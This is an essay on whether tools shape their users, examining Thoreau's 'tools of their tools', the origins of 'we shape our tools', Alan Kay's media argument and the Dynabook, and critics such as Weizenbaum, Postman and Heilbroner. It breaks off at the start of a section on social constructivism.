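# Do tools shape their users? Thoreau's remark, Alan Kay's argument and the evidence

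## Thoreau's remark and the claims it is used to support

Many writers have held that tools change the people who use them. The idea appears in the philosophy of technology, media studies, economic history and arguments about schooling, with examples ranging from the plough to software. One of its best-known statements in English, "men have become the tools of their tools", comes from Henry David Thoreau (1817–1862), the American essayist who lived for two years in a house he built beside Walden Pond, near Concord, Massachusetts. The computer scientist Alan Kay later took up the idea, arguing that a new medium changes how a whole civilisation thinks. Critics reply that people decide what a technology becomes. Historians, economists and psychologists have gathered evidence on particular tools, but it is hard to interpret, partly because "tools shape us" can mean several different things.

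### What Thoreau wrote

The remark comes from Thoreau's journal, in an entry that The Walden Woods Project's *Henry David Thoreau Quotations* dates to 14 July 1845, ten days after he moved into his house at Walden Pond. He first imagined an early human who picked fruit from the bough, used sticks and stones to crack nuts or build a shelter, and lived like a traveller in a tent. The remark follows, with one illustration: the man who "independently plucked the fruits when he was hungry" has become a farmer. Nine years later Thoreau reused the passage in "Economy", the first chapter of *Walden* (1854). He put "But lo!" before the remark and added a second illustration, "he who stood under a tree for shelter, a housekeeper". He then wrote that people no longer camp on the earth for a night, but have "settled down on earth and forgotten heaven".

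Thoreau's complaint covers anything a person acquires as a means and must then labour to keep, whether or not it is a machine. In these examples, the farm holds the farmer in place, rather than his plough, and the house holds the housekeeper. In the *Walden Study Text*, "Economy" opens with young men of Concord who have had the misfortune to inherit farms, barns, cattle and farming tools, things "more easily acquired than got rid of". Thoreau pictures one such heir pushing a barn seventy-five feet by forty down the road of life, and writes that the labouring man "has no time to be anything but a machine".

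Thoreau defined the cost of a thing as the amount of life a person must exchange for it, now or later. He calculated that a labourer earning a dollar a day would need ten to fifteen years to save the $800 or so that an average house near Concord cost. The materials for Thoreau's own house cost $28.12½. When he asked the local assessors who in the town owned a farm free of debt, they could not at once name a dozen people. He wrote that a farmer who does get his house may find that it is "the house that has got him". He applied the same principle to small possessions, and threw three pieces of limestone out of his window when he found that they needed dusting every day.

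The mechanism Thoreau had in mind was mostly upkeep and debt. He did not object to tools themselves. He ranked a knife, an axe, a spade and a wheelbarrow just below the necessaries of life, began his house with a borrowed axe, and had helped improve the graphite his family used to manufacture pencils.

Thoreau does write about machines elsewhere in *Walden*, though his remarks about them support different conclusions. A magnetic telegraph was then planned between Maine and Texas, and he observed that the two states might "have nothing important to communicate". He called inventions of this kind "improved means to an unimproved end". That phrase is close to the opposite of the remark about tools, though readers often group the two together, because a telegraph that carries the same gossip faster does not change its users' aims.

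Thoreau made an economic argument and a moral one about the railroad. The fare to Fitchburg, thirty miles away, was ninety cents, almost a day's wages, so a man who set out on foot would arrive before nightfall while his friend was still earning the fare. The moral argument includes the more famous line, "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us", which leads into a pun on "sleepers", the timbers under the rails. Each one, Thoreau wrote, is a man, an Irishman or a Yankee. He meant the people whose labour went into the railroad, and said little there about the minds of the passengers.

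A less well-known passage comes closest to the modern idea that tools change their users. The trains past Walden Pond ran so regularly that farmers set their clocks by the whistle. Thoreau asked whether people had not become more punctual since the railroad came, and whether they did not "talk and think faster in the depot" than they used to in the stage-coach office. He sounds half admiring when he describes neighbours he was sure would never catch so prompt a train, but who were on the platform when the bell rang. This is one man's impression of one town, but it does concern a change in the users themselves.

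### Who said "we shape our tools"

A later saying, "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us," is now quoted alongside Thoreau's. Its history is complicated and partly concerns buildings, but most people credit it to Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980), the Canadian professor of English who became famous in the 1960s for his ideas about how media were changing the world. For instance, *We become what we behold*, an article in the education magazine Kappan, begins with a version of the line and McLuhan's name.

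Winston Churchill told the Architectural Association in 1924 that "We make our buildings, and afterwards they make us", a line that The Spectator Australia's *Will a new Labour government let architects reshape housing?* (2024) treats as flattery for an audience of young architects. He returned to the idea as prime minister on 28 October 1943, when the Commons had to decide how to replace the chamber that German bombs had destroyed two years earlier. Hansard's *House Of Commons Rebuilding* (1943) records his words as "We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us," and this time he gave reasons. He argued that a member can move from left to right by small steps in a semicircular chamber, but has to cross the floor in front of everybody in an oblong one, where two sides face each other. In his view, this favoured a system of firm parties. He also wanted the room too small to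 seat every member, since a large one would be half empty for nine debates in ten and would put an end to the conversational style of speaking.

James Maxton, who led the Independent Labour Party, replied that Churchill was "straining it too far". He pointed out that the lost chamber was only about 104 years old and that the great things in British parliamentary life had grown up elsewhere. This is a good argument against attachment to that particular room, but a weaker one against the point about oblong and semicircular seating. The Spectator's *Across the Floor of the House* (1943) was also politely sceptical, remarking that Churchill almost made it sound as if Parliament owed as much to its building as to the character of the British people.

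John Culkin published the version about tools in March 1967, in "A Schoolman's Guide to Marshall McLuhan", a *Saturday Review* article explaining McLuhan to teachers. Culkin was a Jesuit priest, a professor of communication at Fordham University in New York and a friend of McLuhan's. The reading note *We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us*, which draws on the website Quote Investigator, gives his words as "Life imitates art. We shape our tools and thereafter they shape us." A 2013 post on the blog McLuhan Galaxy, *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us*, concludes that the line is Culkin's and appears in no published work by McLuhan, but that the idea fits McLuhan's thinking entirely.

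That verdict holds for books and articles, but Columbia also released *The Medium Is the Massage*, an LP of voices and sound effects, in July 1967. William Kuhns, who compiled McLuhan's sayings for the McLuhan estate, credits the familiar sentence to an "anonymous voice" on the LP, preceded by "We become what we behold". Kuhns also lists a variant from side B in which our tools "reshape us", and another entry in which they "remake us". The credits, as the web page *Marshall McLuhan* reproduces them, name McLuhan, Quentin Fiore and Jerome Agel as writers of every track, and Culkin is among the voices.

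McLuhan can therefore be credited with the general idea, and with helping to write the script of a record on which several forms of the saying occur. The earliest printed wording is Culkin's. It is not known whether Culkin first heard it in conversation with McLuhan, who was his friend. There is even less support for attributing to McLuhan a longer form that ends "and then our tools ape us". Kuhns got it second-hand from a podcaster and found nothing to confirm that McLuhan ever said it.

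Writers now quote all these lines together. *What did he mean by that?* cites a 2011 article in *The Guardian* that credits the tools saying to Culkin and presents Thoreau's remark about the railroad and Churchill's about buildings as earlier expressions of much the same thought. The thoughts differ slightly, because Thoreau was complaining, whereas Churchill was pleased with what the old chamber did to its members and wanted more of it. The tools saying can express either attitude, which may be why it has lasted. For example, the blog post *Technology Alone* (2017) describes, with some annoyance, a talk that repeats the line throughout to raise hopes of a "symbiosis between man and machine".

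### Thinking, values and society

Someone who quotes any of these lines may be making a claim about thinking, namely that using a tool changes its users' skills, memory or reasoning. An everyday example would be a driver who, after ten years of following spoken directions, can no longer find the way across town without them. Thoreau's remark about quicker talk in the depot is a claim of this kind.

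A different kind of claim, about values, is that using a tool changes what people want or approve of. For example, a woman might buy a step counter because she enjoys walking, and six months later be pacing her kitchen at eleven at night to reach ten thousand steps. Her physical abilities and reasoning haven't changed, but she has a new aim. Claims of this kind are hard to establish, because people also act differently when a tool merely makes something easier or harder to do. KMWorld's *Technology affects us* gives the example of the telephone, which affected how willing people were to move away from their families. Perhaps they came to care less about living near their parents, or perhaps they cared just as much but found distance easier to bear. They might move away in either case, so the moves alone don't show whether their values changed.

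A claim about society concerns institutions and culture, and it includes people who never use the tool. KMWorld mentions the national highways, which changed life even in small towns and on farms that were not near one. If the grocer closes because most customers now drive to a larger shop by the interchange, the neighbour who has no car loses the grocer too. This can happen without changing how anyone thinks. A tool could also change how a few thousand enthusiasts reason without affecting the wider society. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not necessarily evidence for another, but a good deal of writing on the subject doesn't keep them separate.

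It also matters how strong the influence is supposed to be. Some tools compel, such as a turnstile that opens only to a ticket on a phone and so shuts out travellers without phones. Many more only make certain acts easier and others harder. Churchill's oblong chamber made crossing the floor conspicuous but did not prevent it, and he admitted in the same speech that he had crossed "not only once but twice". His crossings do not refute him, because this weaker kind of influence affects how often people do something across a large group, and allows for exceptions.

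A tool can become harder to refuse as it spreads. No one needs a car in a town where the shops are within walking distance, but if the shops move out to a highway interchange as more people drive, a household without a car has few choices left. Thoreau noticed something similar about the freight trains that brought groceries to the country. He wrote that no man was so independent on his farm "that he can say them nay".

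Technological determinism, in its strong form, is the view that inventions arrive once earlier inventions make them possible, whatever people want, and that they determine how people think and what habits and institutions their society has. In weaker forms, technology only pushes people in a direction, which they may resist. The saying about tools fits a weaker form at best, since it begins with people shaping their tools. KMWorld accepts the label "technodeterminist" but denies that tools shape people in the way a person with a tool shapes a piece of wood. Historians and sociologists of technology have disputed both the strong form and several of the weaker ones.

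### What different kinds of study can show

The easiest way to study whether phone navigation weakens people's sense of direction is to compare people who use it every day with people who seldom do. If the daily users are worse at finding their way unaided, phone use and a poor sense of direction are correlated. But people who get lost easily have the most reason to use the phone, so the weakness may have come before the tool. A researcher can adjust for age, schooling and anything else on record, but not for differences that nobody measured. Churchill's argument from semicircular parliaments made the same kind of comparison. Countries that seat their members in a half-circle differ from Britain in many other ways, any of which might explain how their parties behave.

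A natural experiment makes use of an accident. Suppose phone coverage reached one valley five years before the next only because of where the hills allowed a mast. The residents did not choose their date, so a gap that opens between the valleys in those five years is much better evidence that the phones had an effect than an ordinary comparison would give. The study would lose this advantage if the company had served the richer valley first. Other changes can also happen at the same time. The bomb that drove the Commons into the more spacious chamber of the House of Lords had nothing to do with anyone's style of debate, but it fell during a war that was changing the debates too. Natural experiments have the great advantage of scale, since they can cover whole towns over many years.

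A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance. A researcher might recruit four hundred drivers, toss a coin for each, give half of them a navigation app and ask the others to manage without it, then test everybody after three months. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways no one thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the assignment caused the difference. No other design gives so firm an answer about cause. But the answer usually covers only the volunteers, app and period studied, so a three-month trial would miss a habit that takes ten years to form.

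Trials of individuals are particularly ill-suited to testing claims about society. If the app became so popular that the council stopped putting up road signs, drivers with and without it would all lose the signs, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning whole schools or villages instead of single people. That costs far more, and it is impossible for a tool like writing or print, which spread through entire civilisations over centuries.

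## Alan Kay's argument that a new medium changes how a civilisation thinks

Unlike Thoreau and McLuhan, who commented on tools other people had made, Alan Kay designed tools himself. Time's *An Interview with Computing Pioneer Alan Kay* gives his birth year as 1940 and describes him as one of a handful of people most responsible for the concepts behind personal computing. He took his doctorate at the University of Utah in 1969, then helped to found the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a laboratory that the copier company Xerox set up for long-range research. His group there developed the programming language Smalltalk and the overlapping windows still found on desktop screens. Kay later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Alan Kay* (2004) lists Smalltalk first among the reasons.

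Kay came to his argument after a failure. In the late 1960s he and an engineer, Ed Cheadle, built a desktop computer called FLEX, with a drawing tablet, several windows and something like icons. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), a conversation for the documentary *The Machine that Changed the World*, he recalled that it weighed hundreds of pounds and had a fan that sounded like a 747 taking off. People outside computing rejected it so thoroughly that he called it "a sociological disaster". In 1968, while he was wondering why, he read McLuhan's *Understanding Media* and visited one of the first school tests of Logo, a programming language for children, where he watched pupils write programs that generated poetry and translated English into Pig Latin. He had thought of the computer as a tool or a vehicle, but now decided that it was a medium, like print.

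### The steps of the argument

Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, told this story as a memoir, with the steps of the argument scattered through it. In order, they are:

1. A medium can carry a message only to someone who has already internalised the medium.
2. Learning to use a tool therefore reshapes the person who learns it.
3. Print changed how its readers thought, as well as what they could read.
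4. The computer is also a medium, and its new power is simulation.
5. So the use of personal computers would change the thought patterns of an entire civilisation.

Kay said that a reader recovers a message by subtracting the medium from it, which is possible only after absorbing the medium. A child who is still sounding out letters hears a string of noises instead of the story, while a fluent reader no longer notices the letters. Kay took McLuhan's slogan "the medium is the message" to mean that people have to become the medium if they use it, and he found the thought "pretty scary".

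The example of reading doesn't fully support the word "become". Learning to read certainly changes a person by giving them a skill they can use without effort, but it may not change how they reason about a quarrel or a harvest. That would require transfer, the psychologists' word for improvement at one kind of task that comes from practising another. A pianist has internalised the keyboard as thoroughly as anyone internalises print, and nobody expects her to argue differently because of it. The second premise is therefore safe if it concerns only the skill itself, but Kay needs it to cover reasoning too, and he supports that broader claim with the history of print.

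Following McLuhan, Kay argued that two features of the printed book changed how readers think. People can own a book and read it alone, which weakens the group's influence on what they think. The type is also uniform and rather cold, without the vividness of the present moment, and Kay believed this pushed readers towards abstract ideas that are hard to picture. McLuhan had concluded that the press did more than anything else to turn medieval Europe into a scientific society. Kay conceded that much of McLuhan's work was "obscure and arguable" but thought this claim should be taken seriously.

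The printing press is one historical case, and much else changed in Europe in the same centuries. Early printers also sold almanacs, ballads and devotional pictures, which hardly fit the description of print as a cold and abstract medium. Kay was also careless about how many people could read. In the 1990 interview he said that by 100 or 150 years after 1400, Europe had some 40,000 different books and 80 per cent of the population could read them. Historians' estimates for that period are far lower. According to AES's *Memorial Lecture at 109th*, Kay himself told the Audio Engineering Society in 2000 that general literacy took many centuries to become established. If only a minority could read, print may still have changed society, but it must have done so largely through that minority. Economists have since tried to measure how the press affected the towns that had one, and psychologists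 have compared readers with non-readers in tests.

The fourth premise draws least on McLuhan. Kay's favourite illustration is a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Someone who reads about such a universe in a book must either trust the author or do the mathematics. With a computer, the reader can program the altered law, run it, and see that the planets no longer hold their orbits. Kay called the computer a "pocket universe" for this reason. He also called it the first meta-medium, since it can imitate paper, film or any other medium as well as simulate physical processes. In the 1989 essay he wondered what kind of thinkers children would become if they grew up with a simulator that let them try out and compare the competing theories of past ages.

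This is a good description of something computers can do and books can't. It doesn't follow that most people will use them that way, or that those who do will think differently once they leave the screen. A pupil can watch a simulation of an orbit as passively as she would watch television. A pupil who changes the law of gravity and runs the simulation again is doing what Kay had in mind, but she has to want to do this and know how.

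Kay also moves from a claim about thinking to one about society. Even if every user of a personal computer came to reason differently, a civilisation would change only if there were enough of them and they altered its schools, laws or sciences. Kay knew that the change could be for the worse. He agreed with McLuhan that television had pulled its audience back towards tribal, medieval habits of mind, and he hoped the computer would cancel that out.

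### Children, "writing" and the Dynabook

Kay reasoned that if the computer is a vehicle, a society can wait until high school to offer the equivalent of driving lessons, but if it is a medium, children need it as early as they need pencil and paper. Few people learn to read as adults, and he expected the same to be true of computers.

He also insisted that users must be able to "write" the new medium as well as "read" it. By reading he meant access to materials and tools made by others, and by writing he meant making them for others. Someone who types figures into a colleague's spreadsheet is reading in this sense, while the person who built the spreadsheet was writing. Writers in print make rhetorical tools, which demonstrate and convince, whereas writers of programs make processes, which "simulate and decide". In the 1990 interview Kay added a third part of literacy, familiarity with genres,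 because a Shakespeare play has to be read differently from a modern essay.

To make this possible for a ten-year-old, Kay turned to the psychologist Jerome Bruner and an experiment with water. A child watches an adult pour water from a squat glass into a tall thin one and says that the tall glass holds more. When Bruner hid the glass behind a card, the child said that the amount must be the same, because where would the water go? When he removed the card, the child again said that there was more. Bruner concluded that people have several separate mentalities, which work by doing, by images and by symbols, and which can contradict each other. Kay's group at PARC provided the mouse for doing, icons and windows for images, and Smalltalk for symbols, an approach Kay summed up as "Doing with Images makes Symbols". The group needed about five years and experiments with hundreds of users to find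 a practical design, and Kay admitted that the theory was better for confirming good ideas than for generating them.

Kay took two ideas from Bruner and McLuhan that are in tension: that designers must fit their machines to a mind evolution has already divided up, and that the machine remakes the mind. The ideas are compatible if the three mentalities stay fixed and only what people learn to do with them changes. But Kay never made that distinction clearly, and his talk of changing a civilisation's thought patterns tends to blur it.

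Kay planned to put all this into practice with the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer that children could program. He made a cardboard model in 1968. He also drew a cartoon of two children lying on the grass with wirelessly linked Dynabooks, learning physics by programming their own game of Space War. He wanted the machine to be small enough to carry into a supermarket with a shopping list on it, and he liked the example of Aldus Manutius, the Venetian printer who made books to fit saddlebags. He said computers will be "really valuable when we can lose them". In the doctoral thesis *Tracing the Dynabook*, Maxwell (2006) uses the project to show that desktop computing began as an educational idea, intended for children before office workers.

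Nobody built a Dynabook. Merchant (2017), in the Fast Company interview *The Father Of Mobile Computing Is Not Impressed*, notes that PARC's Alto desktop computer realised some of the concepts in 1973, and that Kay does not think any later product, including the iPad, has met the original specification. The iPad is about the right size, but Kay objected mostly to the limits on what its owner could do with it. In 2013 Fortune's *Alan Kay rips into Apple* relayed his complaint that the original intention had been "symmetric authoring and consuming", and that Apple stopped children from sharing their own programs with other children.

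By this standard, most people who use computers every day are readers at best, so the number of users does not test his conclusion. In the AES lecture he went further and said that a media revolution has not happened until people in general can read and write the medium "at the highest level of ideas" it can represent. By his count, print had existed for 100 years before anyone thought a book dangerous enough to ban, 150 before science emerged, almost 200 before a new kind of political essay appeared and more than 300 before the founding of the United States, which he thought had been argued into existence through the press. The computer was about fifty years old when he gave the lecture.

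That may well be fair, but it makes the argument very hard to refute, because any failure of computers to change how people think can be put down to a lack of fluency. Testing the claim requires a definition of fluency that does not already include better thinking. Kay's reading and writing come fairly close, since a researcher can check whether a child can write a program and then test her on something else. Researchers did roughly this in the schools that taught Logo.

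### The bicycle and the car

In *A bicycle for the mind, redux*, an interview for the magazine Electronic Learning (Schuster, 1994), Kay explained why computers in classrooms had disappointed him. He said schools treated them like toasters, as appliances with a few set functions, when they should have been a material for pupils and teachers to shape. "Put a prosthetic on a healthy limb and it withers," he told Schuster. He compared a bicycle, which amplifies the effort of riders who still have to pedal as hard as they can, with a car, which does the work while the driver's muscles waste away. He thought the industry mostly sold "information cars", full of ready-made solutions, and that people's ability to think withered inside them in the same way. He would not let anyone within fifteen yards of a computer unless he was sure it was a kind of bicycle for them.

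The contrast adds to the 1989 essay's account, in which users change because they learn something, that they can also change because they stop practising something. It is also more useful than the general claim about media because it applies to particular products and even to particular uses of a product. A pupil who asks a program to solve an equation is using it like a car, while one who checks an answer she has worked out is using it like a bicycle.

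But many tools are both at once. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king rejects the gift of writing because people will stop exercising their memories. In Kay's terms he was describing a car, and he probably had a point about memory. Kay credits reading and writing with leading to new forms of exposition and argument. The same tool can weaken one ability and make room for another. Kay came close to saying so in the 1990 television interview, where he said that anything placed between people and direct experience alienates them a little, and that they hope for some amplification in return. If so, even good media involve some loss. Whether the gain outweighs it depends on which ability people need more, and the comparison with muscles is no help in deciding that.

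Kay also told Schuster that teachers need ideas first and that a lot is possible without machinery, which is hard to reconcile with his larger argument. The most profound ideas he knew about computers ran easily on an Apple II, by then a very old machine, and most ideas would do "pretty darn well with a stick in the sand". Perhaps he only meant to discourage schools from buying equipment they had no plan for. Still, if a good teacher can teach most ideas well with a stick, then much of the change in a pupil's thinking comes from the ideas and the teaching, and less of it from the medium.

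### Stealth education and infectious agents

Kay cited Thoreau in a statement for a US National Academy of Engineering workshop, held on 14 December 2007, on how communications technology might help to keep the peace. In *Statement by Alan Kay*, Kay (2008) proposed that the United States put much more effort into "stealthily re-educating the world", and itself, and less into force. Technologies are part of this "stealth education", he wrote, because their form can have gradual effects that nobody notices at first. He supported the point with three sayings: the one about tools, which he credited to McLuhan; Thoreau's remark, slightly altered to "We become the tools of our tools"; and one he attributed to the Amish, that what you take into your hands you take into your heart.

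These three do not support the same claim. The Amish saying is about values, while the rest of Kay's statement is mainly about thinking. Kay read Thoreau's remark as a warning that electronic devices would return people to oral and tribal ways of thought, but Thoreau was complaining about upkeep and debt. He can be quoted to support the general suspicion that possessions control their owners, but he had no theory of media.

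Kay concluded that if media are not neutral, people should be as careful about inventing and releasing new ones as they would be with "infectious biological agents with no vaccines". His main example was television, which he called one of the most pernicious and dangerous media a society could introduce, because it can displace media that carry important ideas better and hardly anyone notices the loss.

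Laboratories can contain a germ and test it, and its effects usually appear within days or weeks. By Kay's own dates, the effects of print took between one and three centuries, so no trial before release would have revealed them. It is also unclear who would contain a new medium. In the 1990 interview, Kay said that the Catholic Church at first saw printing as a way to get more Latin Bibles and thought of suppressing it only when it was too late. A rule strict enough to keep out television would very probably have kept out the press too, and its enforcers would have believed they were protecting the public. Kay would presumably reply that print was worth the risk and television was not, but he could say so because he knew how both turned out.

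"Stealth" raises a related problem. Designers who believe their product changes how people think, and don't tell them, are making a decision for those people. Kay clearly meant something benign, such as literacy and science, but slot machine manufacturers also rely on effects that customers don't notice.

In the same statement, Kay asked whether the difficulty of learning to read and write might itself be the real benefit, once people have overcome it. This is his best-known thought about difficulty, and he asked the same about mathematics, science and engineering. The idea seems to follow from the 1989 premises. If people change because they learn a medium, then a medium that takes no learning won't change them, at least not in that way.

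Difficulty isn't necessarily what makes learning a medium valuable. A badly designed tax form is difficult, but completing it doesn't make anyone wiser. FLEX was difficult, and Kay spent the following years making computers easier. More plausibly, some valuable skills, such as following a long written argument, are hard because people have no inborn talent for them, and the benefit comes from the skill rather than the effort. A teacher who found a way to halve the effort without losing the skill would help pupils. Kay should agree, since his group built its interface for that purpose and another of his sayings from PARC was "Simple things should be simple, complex things should be possible."

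Kay's own example of television also shows that a medium can have large effects without being difficult, since nobody has to learn to watch it. If television harms thinking, it does so by taking up hours that people would have spent on something else. That explanation doesn't depend on McLuhan's idea of internalising a medium.

### Why easy products win

By 2017 two billion people owned smartphones, and Kay had a theory of why they owned those and not Dynabooks. It starts from *Human Universals*, a book in which the anthropologist Donald Brown collected the features found in every known society, such as language, stories, kinship and revenge. Kay contrasted these with inventions that only some societies have had, such as agriculture, writing, deductive mathematics, empirical science and equal rights, which are harder to learn because people are less predisposed to them. He told Merchant that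 anyone who wants to make a lot of money should take the top twenty universals and build a technological amplifier for each. The telephone amplified talk. Kay argued that because nobody had to learn how to use it, it was bound to "completely triumph over anything that requires you to learn something", and that it moved society a step back towards oral culture. He said much the same of chat and tweets, which he regards as speech written down.

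If this were strictly true, designers would be responsible for very little. A designer could make something easy that sold or something demanding that nobody bought, and the public would end up with the easy thing either way. Kay anticipated this in 1994, when he said that many students would reject the bicycle if it were a new product, because it is hard to learn.

But "completely triumph" is an exaggeration. The telephone did not replace writing, and many people now type messages because they would rather not talk. Millions learned to drive, touch-type and play the guitar. Reading is the clearest counterexample. It takes years to learn, yet it spread to almost everyone in rich countries because churches, states and parents put children in schools, so its spread did not depend on persuading customers one by one. On this view, easy products have a strong advantage in a market, while the success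 of hard ones depends on whether some institution will pay for people to learn them. That leaves a good deal of choice, though much of it lies with ministries and school boards and little with engineers.

Designers also have some choice. Several of Kay's complaints in the Fast Company interview concern decisions that Apple could have made differently without losing customers. iPhone users had to shake the phone to undo an action, which almost nobody knew and few apps supported, so they were less free to explore and make mistakes than users of the 1984 Macintosh. Kay had urged Steve Jobs to give the iPad a pen and somewhere to keep it, telling him that the device was perfect for two-year-olds and ninety-two-year-olds, "but everybody in-between learns to use tools". Kay said yes when Merchant asked whether Apple or Jobs bore some of the blame for how things had turned out. He also said that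 he and his colleagues had understood the dangers from the start, having read McLuhan, but were too few to "out-race the American Industrial Revolution".

Kay said in that interview, almost in passing, that an oral society does not change merely because it acquires a way to write. It also needs the habits of structure and thought that go with literate culture, he said, and some of Bruner's students had studied this in Africa. In 1989 he had written that "the very use" of a new medium would change a civilisation's thought patterns, and in 2007 that anthropologists could ascribe the difference between oral and literate cultures only to the mental changes that come with learning to read and write. Neither statement holds as written if a society can take up writing and carry on thinking as before.

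The claim that remains is weaker and more believable. A medium makes certain ways of thinking possible or easier, and people acquire them if someone teaches the medium in the right way and the surrounding culture has a use for them. Kay in effect said this in 2000, when he made general literacy a condition of any revolution in media, and it agrees with his remark about the stick in the sand. The claim also implies that the same device can have different effects in different schools or countries, which is hard to reconcile with technological determinism, even though Kay's most quotable lines are deterministic. It makes evidence harder to interpret too, because any study of people who learned a medium at school has to separate the effects of the medium from those of schooling.

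Kay's idea of a designer's duty has moved in the same direction. In a letter dated 18 July 2025, *I was asked, “What advice would you give a young creator?”* (Steve Jobs Archive), he wrote that creators have a duty to help their society understand the implications of what they create. He thinks he did a fair amount of this but should have put at least ten times as much effort into helping schools and companies understand. He also wrote that powerful technologies should not simply spread as fast as industry can scale them, and that people need to ask "Should we?" as well as "Can we?". In this version, designers carry out their duty openly, and if the effect of a medium depends on how people learn to use it, explaining it is a large part of their job.

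### Engelbart, Weizenbaum, Winograd and Flores, and Postman

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, made a similar argument before Kay. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, published in 1962, two years before McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, he treated a person and their language, equipment, methods and training as one system, and argued that a change in any part would lead to changes in the others. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. If every pencil were that clumsy, he suggested, people would keep fewer records and might well have developed different concepts. This is a better-developed version of Kay's second premise, because it includes training and methods from the start, while Kay had to add them later.

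Engelbart and Kay differed over who should do the learning. Engelbart wanted to help professionals with complex problems and was willing to train them for a long time. In 1968 he showed his system to about 3,000 people in San Francisco, and Kay, who was there, later compared him to Moses opening the Red Sea. But Kay also thought Engelbart had completely neglected how people would learn the system. Users had to memorise hundreds of commands, and Kay said it was like a violin, wonderful for anyone prepared to become a violinist. His objection is surprising because he later suggested that difficulty might be the real benefit. He can reply that memorising commands teaches only the commands, but then he has to say what else each hard thing teaches.

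Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about how computers affect people's values. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's typed statements back into questions. He was shaken when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers encourage people to see themselves as machines and to treat every human problem as a calculation. He thought people ought not to hand over some tasks to a computer, even if it could do them, because they call for judgement and compassion. Kay saw a child with a simulated universe as a young scientist, but Weizenbaum described compulsive programmers who neglected food, sleep and other people for the sake of worlds in which they alone made the laws. These programmers had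 learned to write the medium fluently, and had acquired a taste for control.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores wrote in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being". Winograd had written a celebrated early AI program that understood typed English about toy blocks, and Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's Chile. They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that a carpenter at work does not think about the hammer until it breaks or goes missing. They argued that most skilled activity does not consist of manipulating representations in the head. This conflicts with Kay's view of media as ways to represent ideas and of learning as a progression towards symbols.

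They also shifted attention from the single user to the group. Flores's company sold a program, The Coordinator, that required office workers to label their messages as requests, promises and so on, so that everybody could see who had committed to what. Such a tool can change how an office runs within weeks, whether or not anyone reasons differently. Critics, most prominently the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, objected that the labels disciplined the staff and served whoever was keeping track of the promises. Winograd's more recent worries are also about conduct and institutions. *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025), his slides for a talk on 30 October 2025, lists the erosion of trust, the displacement of human relationships and the abandoning of responsibility among his concerns about AI, but not weakened reasoning. He also complained in the slides that speculation about salvation or apocalypse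 distracts people from problems they already have.

Kay most often sounds like Neil Postman, who taught media studies at New York University. Kay told Merchant that television was the last technology people should be allowed to release "without a surgeon general's warning", and described the remark as very Postman. He also took from Postman the idea that schools should train children to be "media guerrillas", able to notice and resist the many forces competing for their minds. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), Postman had argued that television turns politics, religion and news into entertainment, a view close to Kay's.

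Postman and Kay disagreed about computers. Postman opened *Technopoly* (1992) with Plato's story of the king who rejected writing, and faulted him only for seeing the losses and none of the gains. He then weighed the computer in the same way, and asked who would gain and who would lose. He thought large organisations such as armies, airlines and banks had clearly gained, but he was much less sure about teachers, bricklayers and the other people who were told to be enthusiastic. He also doubted that children were failing at school for lack of information or machines. Kay would agree about the information, but he still hoped that the right machine, used by the right people, could do for thought what print had done. Kay rarely asked who would gain and who would lose. He wrote about what a medium does to "us", or to a civilisation, as though it affected everybody in the same way.

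## Objections from historians and sociologists of technology

Kay wrote as though a medium arrives and a civilisation then changes. Historians and sociologists of technology have argued for decades about whether events happen in that order. Many of them use "technological determinism" only as a criticism, so in fairness this section begins with someone who defended a version of the idea.

### Heilbroner's case for determinism

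Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) divided this idea into the claims that technology develops in a fixed order and that each stage imposes a certain kind of organisation on society.

He based his argument for a fixed order on how inventions appear. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and big leaps are rare. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists could roughly predict what technology would be capable of in 25 or even 50 years. The reason is that an invention needs both knowledge and skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large,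 accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one even in the eighteenth century.

Heilbroner pointed out that craftsmen of the hand-mill era could work at home and vary their hours. A steam-powered factory needed its workers in one place while the machinery was running, and it needed managers to coordinate them. He thought this was true whoever owned the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but used much the same industrial technology as the capitalist countries, so he suggested that Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist".

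The first half of Marx's sentence is weaker than the second. Many feudal lords tried to stamp out hand-mills because they wanted tenants to pay to use their water-mills. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' millstones and paved his parlour with them. Heilbroner avoided this difficulty by taking "hand-mill" to mean late medieval technology in general, but that makes the claim much vaguer.

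Heilbroner raised good objections to his own case. Engineers liked to say that the typewriter had brought women into offices, yet Japan had women office workers and hardly used typewriters. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but caught on only in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". He thought that machines seem to drive history mainly in periods like his own, when markets or planners push new technology forward and governments have few means of controlling it.

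Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article and credits it with renewing the debate among historians. The article is entirely about society, and Heilbroner explicitly set aside the effect of radio and television on attitudes. Even if his argument about factories is right, it doesn't establish Kay's claim about minds.

### The bicycle and the television set

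The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker attacked the idea that technologies develop in a fixed order. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) proposed that historians ask which social groups cared about a device and what problem each group wanted it to solve. This approach is the best-known form of social constructivism about technology, the view that social groups decide what a technology becomes and what it does.

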